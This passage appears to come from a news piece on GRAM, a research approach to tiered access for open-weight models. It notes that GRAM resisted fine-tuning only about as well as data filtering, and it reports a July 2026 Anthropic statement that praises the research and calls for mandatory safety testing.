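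GRAM could also allow tiered access to open-weight models, where refusals and account checks offer little protection. A developer could publish the weights without the sensitive modules and keep the complete model on its own servers. But in the experiments, GRAM resisted fine-tuning only about as well as data filtering did. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei named the GRAM research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. He also called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.
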